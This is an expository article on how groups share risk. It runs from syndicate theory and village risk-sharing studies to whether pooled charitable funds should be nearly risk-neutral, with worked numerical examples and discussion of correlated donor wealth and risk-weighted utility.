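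The gap may arise because executives allow for the costs of bankruptcy and emergency financing, which Smith's model includes in the payoffs, but he cites an analysis by Eric Bickel suggesting these costs are too small to explain it. Managers may also be protecting themselves. A manager whose risk tolerance is a sixth of his wealth, all of it tied up in the company, would want the company's risk tolerance to be a sixth of its value. Smith thinks most managers try to serve the shareholders but look at each gamble in isolation and give too much weight to losses, and that performance reviews reinforce the habit. His figures describe what a company should do for its shareholders, so executives' interview answers can't refute them.

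Smith also does not recommend maximising the company's market value, the usual advice in finance. In his model, the market price of a small gamble is reduced by twice the risk premium that shareholders would assign to it, because the price reflects the value of one more share and ignores the larger benefit from the earlier ones. The gamble for $5 million or nothing would sell for $1.80 million. A company that went by market prices would therefore choose a sure $2 million, although all three shareholders would prefer the gamble.

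### Do households share risk this way?

Farming villages offer a test of the theory, because neighbours can help each other with gifts and loans when a crop fails or someone falls ill. If they share risk efficiently, each household's spending should depend on the group's total resources and not on that household's own luck. When the total changes, spending should also change more in the more risk-tolerant households.

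Mazzocco and Saini (2008), in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, tested whether households have the same risk preferences, using monthly records from three Indian villages between 1975 and 1985. For each pair of households, they estimated how each household's spending, including the value of its leisure, varied with the pair's total. If the two have the same risk preferences, the one with the stronger claim should spend more at every total. If their preferences differ, the more cautious household may spend more in bad times and less in good times, so their spending curves cross. Based on these crossings, they rejected identical preferences for about 25%, 16% and 35% of the pairs in the three villages.

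They then tested two predictions of efficient sharing that allow for such differences: a household's non-labour income should not affect its spending once the pair's total is known, and its spending should never fall when that total rises. Both tests rejected efficient sharing in all three villages, though the income test did so for only 2% to 5% of pairs. Within castes, the tests found a violation in just one of the 13 castes. Households also made most of their gifts within their caste (83% by value in the village of Aurepalle).

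The published version of the study (2012) presented this as a case where allowing for different preferences changed the answer, because the standard test had rejected efficiency in all 13 castes. In a comment on the paper, Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018) found that the standard test's results were wrong. One column of the table showed the wrong coefficients, and the caste tests used village averages instead of caste averages. After both corrections, the standard test rejects efficiency in five castes, and in only one after adjusting for running 13 tests at once. Mazzocco and Saini acknowledged the errors. The evidence that castes share risk well is as strong as before, but there is now much less evidence that differences in risk tolerance matter for detecting it.

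Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues (2014), in *Heterogeneity and risk sharing in village economies*, applied Wilson's result more directly, to monthly data from villages in Thailand. They assumed efficient sharing and inferred each household's relative risk tolerance from how strongly its consumption moved with the village's. Tolerances varied widely and were not significantly related to wealth, and the data did not reject full risk sharing. Because they inferred tolerances from the shares, they could not use the same numbers to check the share formula. But they also estimated tolerances from the households' investments, without assuming full sharing, and in most villages the two sets of estimates were positively correlated.

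In the Thai study, a village's total consumption had a monthly standard deviation of about 13%, a common risk that no arrangement among neighbours could remove. The average household would have paid to eliminate it. But the most risk-tolerant households would have been worse off without it, by the equivalent of several percent of mean consumption, because their neighbours in effect paid them to absorb losses in the village's bad months.

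### When members misreport their risks

Efficient sharing requires members to report their own risks accurately, and they may have reason not to. Anthropelos (2012), in *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing*, studies people who bring their own risks to the group and agree to apply the efficient sharing rule to whatever they report. Each person's report affects both the price of the risk and the amount traded, so members understate their own exposure and claim to already hold some of the others'.

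Suppose two people each have a risk tolerance of $50,000, and one of them owns a gamble with a standard deviation of $50,000. Under honest sharing, she would sell him half of it, which would cut their total premium from $25,000 to $12,500. In the strategic equilibrium, she reports only three quarters of the gamble, and he claims to already hold a quarter of the same risk. The rule then transfers a quarter of the gamble instead of half. Their total premium falls to $15,625, so they still get three quarters of the possible saving.

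When all members are equally risk-averse, misreporting reduces the volume of trade by a fraction 1/n in a group of n, so its effect shrinks as the group grows. If one person in a group of 100 owned the gamble, misreporting would raise the total premium from $250 to only about $252.

People can also misreport their beliefs. *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games* (Anthropelos and Kardaras, 2014) finds that when two people who are both close to risk-neutral do this, they again trade half the efficient amount. If only one is close to risk-neutral, that person does better in the strategic game than under honest sharing, because the other needs to shed risk and accepts a worse price. The member best able to bear the group's risk may therefore gain least from an honest agreement.

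## Does the result make pooled philanthropic funds nearly risk-neutral?

A charitable fund that pools money from thousands of donors looks like a very large syndicate. One could argue as follows that it should almost ignore risk:

1. The donors form a syndicate, because they choose a gamble together and all care about the result.
2. Their risk tolerances therefore add up.
3. Each grant or investment is small compared with that sum.
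4. The risk of each one is largely independent of the donors' other resources.

If all four premises hold, the fund should come close to maximising expected value. This reconstruction combines arguments that people usually make separately. Insurance provides a close parallel. In *Size Matters*, Sharpe and Tani describe it as well known that an insurance syndicate of risk-averse members approaches risk-neutrality as it grows, if the members' incomes are uncorrelated with its payoffs.

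Suppose a fund has 10,000 donors, each with a risk tolerance of $50,000. Their combined risk tolerance is $500 million, so an investment with a standard deviation of $1 million has a risk premium of only $1,000. But this calculation assumes that each donor bears one ten-thousandth of the risk.

### Outcomes that nobody can divide

If a fund with 10,000 donors makes a profit of $1 million, it can pay each donor $100. It can't divide 1,000 saved lives among them in the same way, because a donor who cares about saving lives cares about all 1,000, however many other donors there are. Economists call this kind of undivided outcome a public good.

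Let x be the number of lives the fund saves and vᵢ(x) the utility of donor i. An efficient decision still maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of utilities, but there is no sharing rule, because the same x appears in every term. The group's marginal utility is

μ(x) = λ₁v₁′(x) + … + λₙvₙ′(x)

With each extra life, donor i's term falls by a fraction 1/ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is the donor's risk tolerance, now a number of lives. The total falls by an average of these fractions, in which each donor's weight wᵢ is his or her part of the total, λᵢvᵢ′/μ. The group's tolerance ρ therefore satisfies

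1/ρ = w₁/ρ₁ + … + wₙ/ρₙ

This makes ρ a weighted harmonic mean of the members' tolerances, which always lies between the lowest and the highest. Two equally weighted donors with tolerances of 100 and 300 lives have a joint tolerance of 150. If they could divide the lives like money, it would be 400, the sum of their tolerances. For an even chance of saving 40 lives or none, the cautious donor's risk premium is 2 lives and the bold donor's is 0.67. The pair's premium is the average, 1.33 lives. With a joint tolerance of 400, it would be 0.5.

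Adding donors with the same risk tolerance doesn't raise the fund's tolerance. Ten thousand donors with a tolerance of 100 lives each have a joint tolerance of 100 lives. Adding a risk-neutral donor does raise it, but by less than in an ordinary syndicate, where he would take on all the risk and make the group risk-neutral. In a pooled philanthropic fund, he can't take on the other donors' risk. If he and a donor with a tolerance of 100 lives have equal weight, their joint tolerance is 200 lives.

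*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* raises the same problem for public investment. Arrow and Lind's result requires each person's share of a project to shrink as the population grows, but the benefit of a public good to each person doesn't shrink when more people enjoy it. Suppose a flood barrier is worth $1,000 on average to each resident of a city, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and each resident has a risk tolerance of $50,000. The risk premium is $250 per resident, a quarter of the average benefit, whether the city has a thousand residents or ten million.

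The note also excludes projects that must grow with the population, such as an electricity grid. A fund that makes larger grants as it attracts more donors has a similar problem.

Some of a fund's risk is purely financial, however, and donors can divide that part. Suppose they promise to refill the fund whenever an investment fails. A loss of $1 million then costs each of the 10,000 donors $100, and the fund saves as many lives as it would have without the loss. The donors bear the risk in their own spending, where their risk tolerances add up. The same is true if a fund lends money and returns the repayments to its donors. But most gifts are final, and promises to refill a fund are hard to enforce. Muermann and Smetters (2019) point out in *Optimal Endowment Investing* that an endowment can't commit future generations to donate in hard economic times.

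Donors who value every life equally, whether it is the first the fund saves or the thousandth, already have an infinite tolerance for risk in lives before they join the fund. A defender of the argument can also reply that many donors are like this. A group of them has the same infinite tolerance, but pooling did not create it. These donors may still be averse to financial risk, because the second million dollars may save fewer lives than the first. How much financial risk they should take depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls.

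### Another reason for large endowments to take risks

Muermann and Smetters argue that large endowments should take substantial risks, but their reason is unrelated to sharing risk among donors. In their model, donors give too little because each benefits from the others' gifts. If the endowment invests riskily, donors worry that it will run short and give more as a precaution. Under certain conditions on their utility functions, the extra giving more than offsets the harm from the added risk, so every donor is better off.

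In a version of the model with logarithmic utility, suppose 100 donors have $100,000 each, and each values both the money they keep and the total in the fund. Without any risk, each gives $990 and the fund receives $99,000. All would be much better off if everyone gave $50,000, but no one has a reason to do so alone.

Now suppose the fund commits in advance to an even chance of winning or losing about $92,000. The gamble has no expected profit, but each donor now gives $1,538. The fund receives $154,000 and ends up with either $246,000 or $62,000. To each donor, this is as good as a fund certain to have $123,000. Each donor values the increase from $99,000 far more than the extra $548 they give.

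Every donor in this model bears all of the fund's risk. The investment policy works because donors dislike that risk, so the model doesn't support the idea that pooling makes them risk-neutral. The policy also works only if donors know about it and respond with larger gifts. In data on university endowments, Muermann and Smetters find that gifts per potential donor are larger where endowments hold more risky assets. This fits the model, but universities might also take more risk because their donors are generous.

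### Donors who are small beside their cause

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, often defend risk-taking on different grounds. *Salary or startup?*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Sam, a software engineer deciding whether to leave Google and start a company. If he gives the money away, a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, whereas a tenth Ferrari would add little to his own happiness.

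The difference matters because startup returns are uneven. The article cites a study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of American startups with venture capital, in which the founding team's shares were worth $9.2 million on average, although two thirds of teams got less than $1 million. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 would value this prospect the same as a certain $0.9 million, while a donor who faces constant returns would value it at the full $9.2 million. 80,000 Hours adds that this holds only if Sam's gifts don't become so large that they use up a cause's best opportunities.

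The proviso makes the argument weaker for a large fund. Suppose a cause has $1 billion in total, and the good it does rises with the logarithm of that amount. Its risk tolerance is then $1 billion, however many donors it has. A donor whose gift has an independent risk with a standard deviation of $100,000 should allow a risk premium of about $5. A pooled fund whose gift has a standard deviation of $300 million should allow about $45 million. Risk therefore matters more as the fund grows, whereas the argument implied that growth would bring the fund closer to risk-neutrality.

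How risk-neutral donors should be also depends on the charity. Tomasik (2013) thinks they should be roughly risk-neutral about large charities that can easily expand, such as Vegan Outreach, whose budget was about $1 million. A few hundred thousand dollars more would do almost as much good per dollar as the money it already had. He reaches the opposite conclusion for a new charity with few funders, because the project can't start without its first money, and a windfall may be more than the charity can use.

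Tomasik also guesses that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, since he would struggle to find hundreds of excellent charities. If the value of money follows a power function, a ratio in that range implies a relative risk aversion of 0.10 to 0.17. A billion-dollar fund would then have a risk tolerance of $5.7 billion to $10 billion. This is one donor's guess about his own giving, but it shows that a fund can have noticeably diminishing returns and still be far more tolerant of risk than a private investor with the same wealth. *Risk aversion*, an online introduction for effective altruists, likewise concludes that altruists should be close to risk-neutral about money.

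A fund can slow its diminishing returns further by supporting many causes. Suppose several causes are equally important but already have different amounts of money, spaced evenly from zero. The fund gives to the cause with the least money until it matches the next, then gives to both until they match the third, and so on. If the fund's budget doubles, the number of causes it supports and the funding level it raises them to each increase by 41%.

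With a relative risk aversion of 2 within each cause, doubling the budget then halves the value of an extra dollar. In a single cause with no other funding, doubling the budget would cut that value to a quarter. Variety has therefore reduced the fund's relative risk aversion from 2 to 1. It would have stayed at 2 if all the causes had started with nothing, because the fund would have spread its money equally among them from the beginning.

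### When donors lose money together

Even a very small donor has reason to be cautious if the other donors' money rises and falls with his own. Tomasik takes this point from Paul Christiano, who observed that charities tend to have more money when the stock market does well. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, donations to Yale fell by 28% and individual donations to MIT by 32%, while the market fell by 38%.

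Tomasik imagines a charity that prevents one unit of suffering with each dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units with each dollar after that. If the charity has $110 million in a good market and $90 million in a bad one, an extra dollar does more good in the bad market. Suppose the two markets are equally likely and an investment gains $20 in the good one and loses $18 in the bad one. Its expected profit is $1, but the expected good it does is zero, because the $20 gained prevents 18 units of suffering and the $18 lost would also have prevented 18. The same investment would be worthwhile if its result were independent of the market.

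A small donor who ignores this makes the same mistake as a fund manager who looks only at her own part of a portfolio. Suppose a foundation divides $500 million equally among 500 managers, and each can bet her $1 million at even money with a 60% chance of winning. Each manager's sum is tiny beside the foundation's wealth, so each might decide to bet it all. If the bets are independent, the foundation ends up with about $600 million, with a standard deviation of about $22 million. If the managers all bet on the same event, the foundation has a 40% chance of losing everything. Donors to one cause are in the same position as these managers when they all buy the same shares.

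The size of the effect is uncertain. Tomasik doubts that it is large, because a charity's returns diminish much more slowly than an individual's. Poor households also depend on harvests, local wages, aid and government services, which don't follow share prices closely from year to year. The link may be stronger over decades. If other donors to a cause invest too cautiously, a small donor can bring the cause's combined portfolio closer to the right level of risk by taking more risk than they do.

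Startups are a partial exception to the case for caution because much of a startup's risk is specific to that company. Founders usually can't sell most of their shares, since buyers suspect that the founders know of hidden problems or will work less hard after selling. A startup must therefore offer an unusually high expected return to attract founders who care about their own wealth. A small donor can be nearly risk-neutral about the company-specific risk and earn that extra return for the cause.

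But startups also tend to rise and fall with the market, so other donors may need to compensate. Suppose a cause's donors want their combined wealth to move by 0.6% whenever the stock market moves by 1%, as it would with 60% in ordinary shares and the rest in safe bonds. If a fifth of their wealth is in startups that move twice as much as the market, the startups contribute 0.4 percentage points. The donors should then hold only a quarter of their remaining wealth in ordinary shares.

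This problem is especially acute for donors who became rich through artificial intelligence, because their wealth and much of their fellow donors' wealth may depend on the same few companies. Many employees of the leading AI companies hold most of their wealth in their employer's shares, in some cases because they are not yet free to sell. When Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, they sold fewer than buyers wanted. In July, semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value.

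If a hundred such donors pool their shares, they remove little of this risk, because the shares already rise and fall nearly together. Selling some of the shares and buying other assets would remove more. The donors would then have money to give after a crash, when other donors had least, but they would have less to give if AI shares continued to rise.

### Aversion to risk in the good itself

A donor can be cautious even if every dollar does the same amount of good. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes the diminishing value of money from a dislike of risk in how much good is done. In her theory, a person starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. If the weight is the chance itself, the result is ordinary expected utility.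 A risk-avoidant person uses smaller weights, such as the square of the chance.

Suppose a donor has $200 to give to two charities. Each charity does either one or two units of good per $100, with equal probability and independently of the other. The expected good is three units whether she gives everything to one charity or splits the money. But if she weights each unit by the square of the chance of doing at least that much good, giving to one charity is worth 2.5 and splitting is worth 2.625, because splitting makes it less likely that all her money does badly. An expected utility maximiser would have no reason to split.

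Such a donor does not always choose the safest programme. Buchak compares three programmes: one brings a small, certain improvement, one makes a catastrophe less likely, and one makes an extraordinary success more likely. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −100 and a success 100, each has a 5% chance, and the ordinary outcome is worth zero. The expected good then rises by one unit whether a programme adds 1.11 units to the ordinary outcome, lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, or raises the chance of success by one point.

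If the donor squares the chances, however, preventing catastrophe is worth 1.91 units, the steady improvement is worth 1.00 and the chance of success is worth only 0.11. She prefers to fund preventing catastrophe, even though it will probably make no difference, because it works like insurance against the worst outcome. If she also dislikes not knowing the probabilities, she may prefer the steady improvement instead.

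Wilson's theorem assumes that every member maximises expected utility, so it doesn't show how a group should combine attitudes like these. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes, those of the people they want to help, or some objective standard. She also asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. A donor who wants her own money to make a difference may reject a gamble that she would accept as part of everyone's giving.

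For example, suppose that each of a set of ambitious grants has an independent 4% chance of a great success. A donor who makes five of them has an 82% chance of no success, while a fund that makes 100 has only about a 2% chance of none. But twenty donors who make five grants each also make 100 in total, so together they have the same expected number of successes as the fund, four, and the same probability of any given total. Joining the fund makes a donor more likely to have contributed to a success, but if the grants are the same, it does not change the number of successes in the world.
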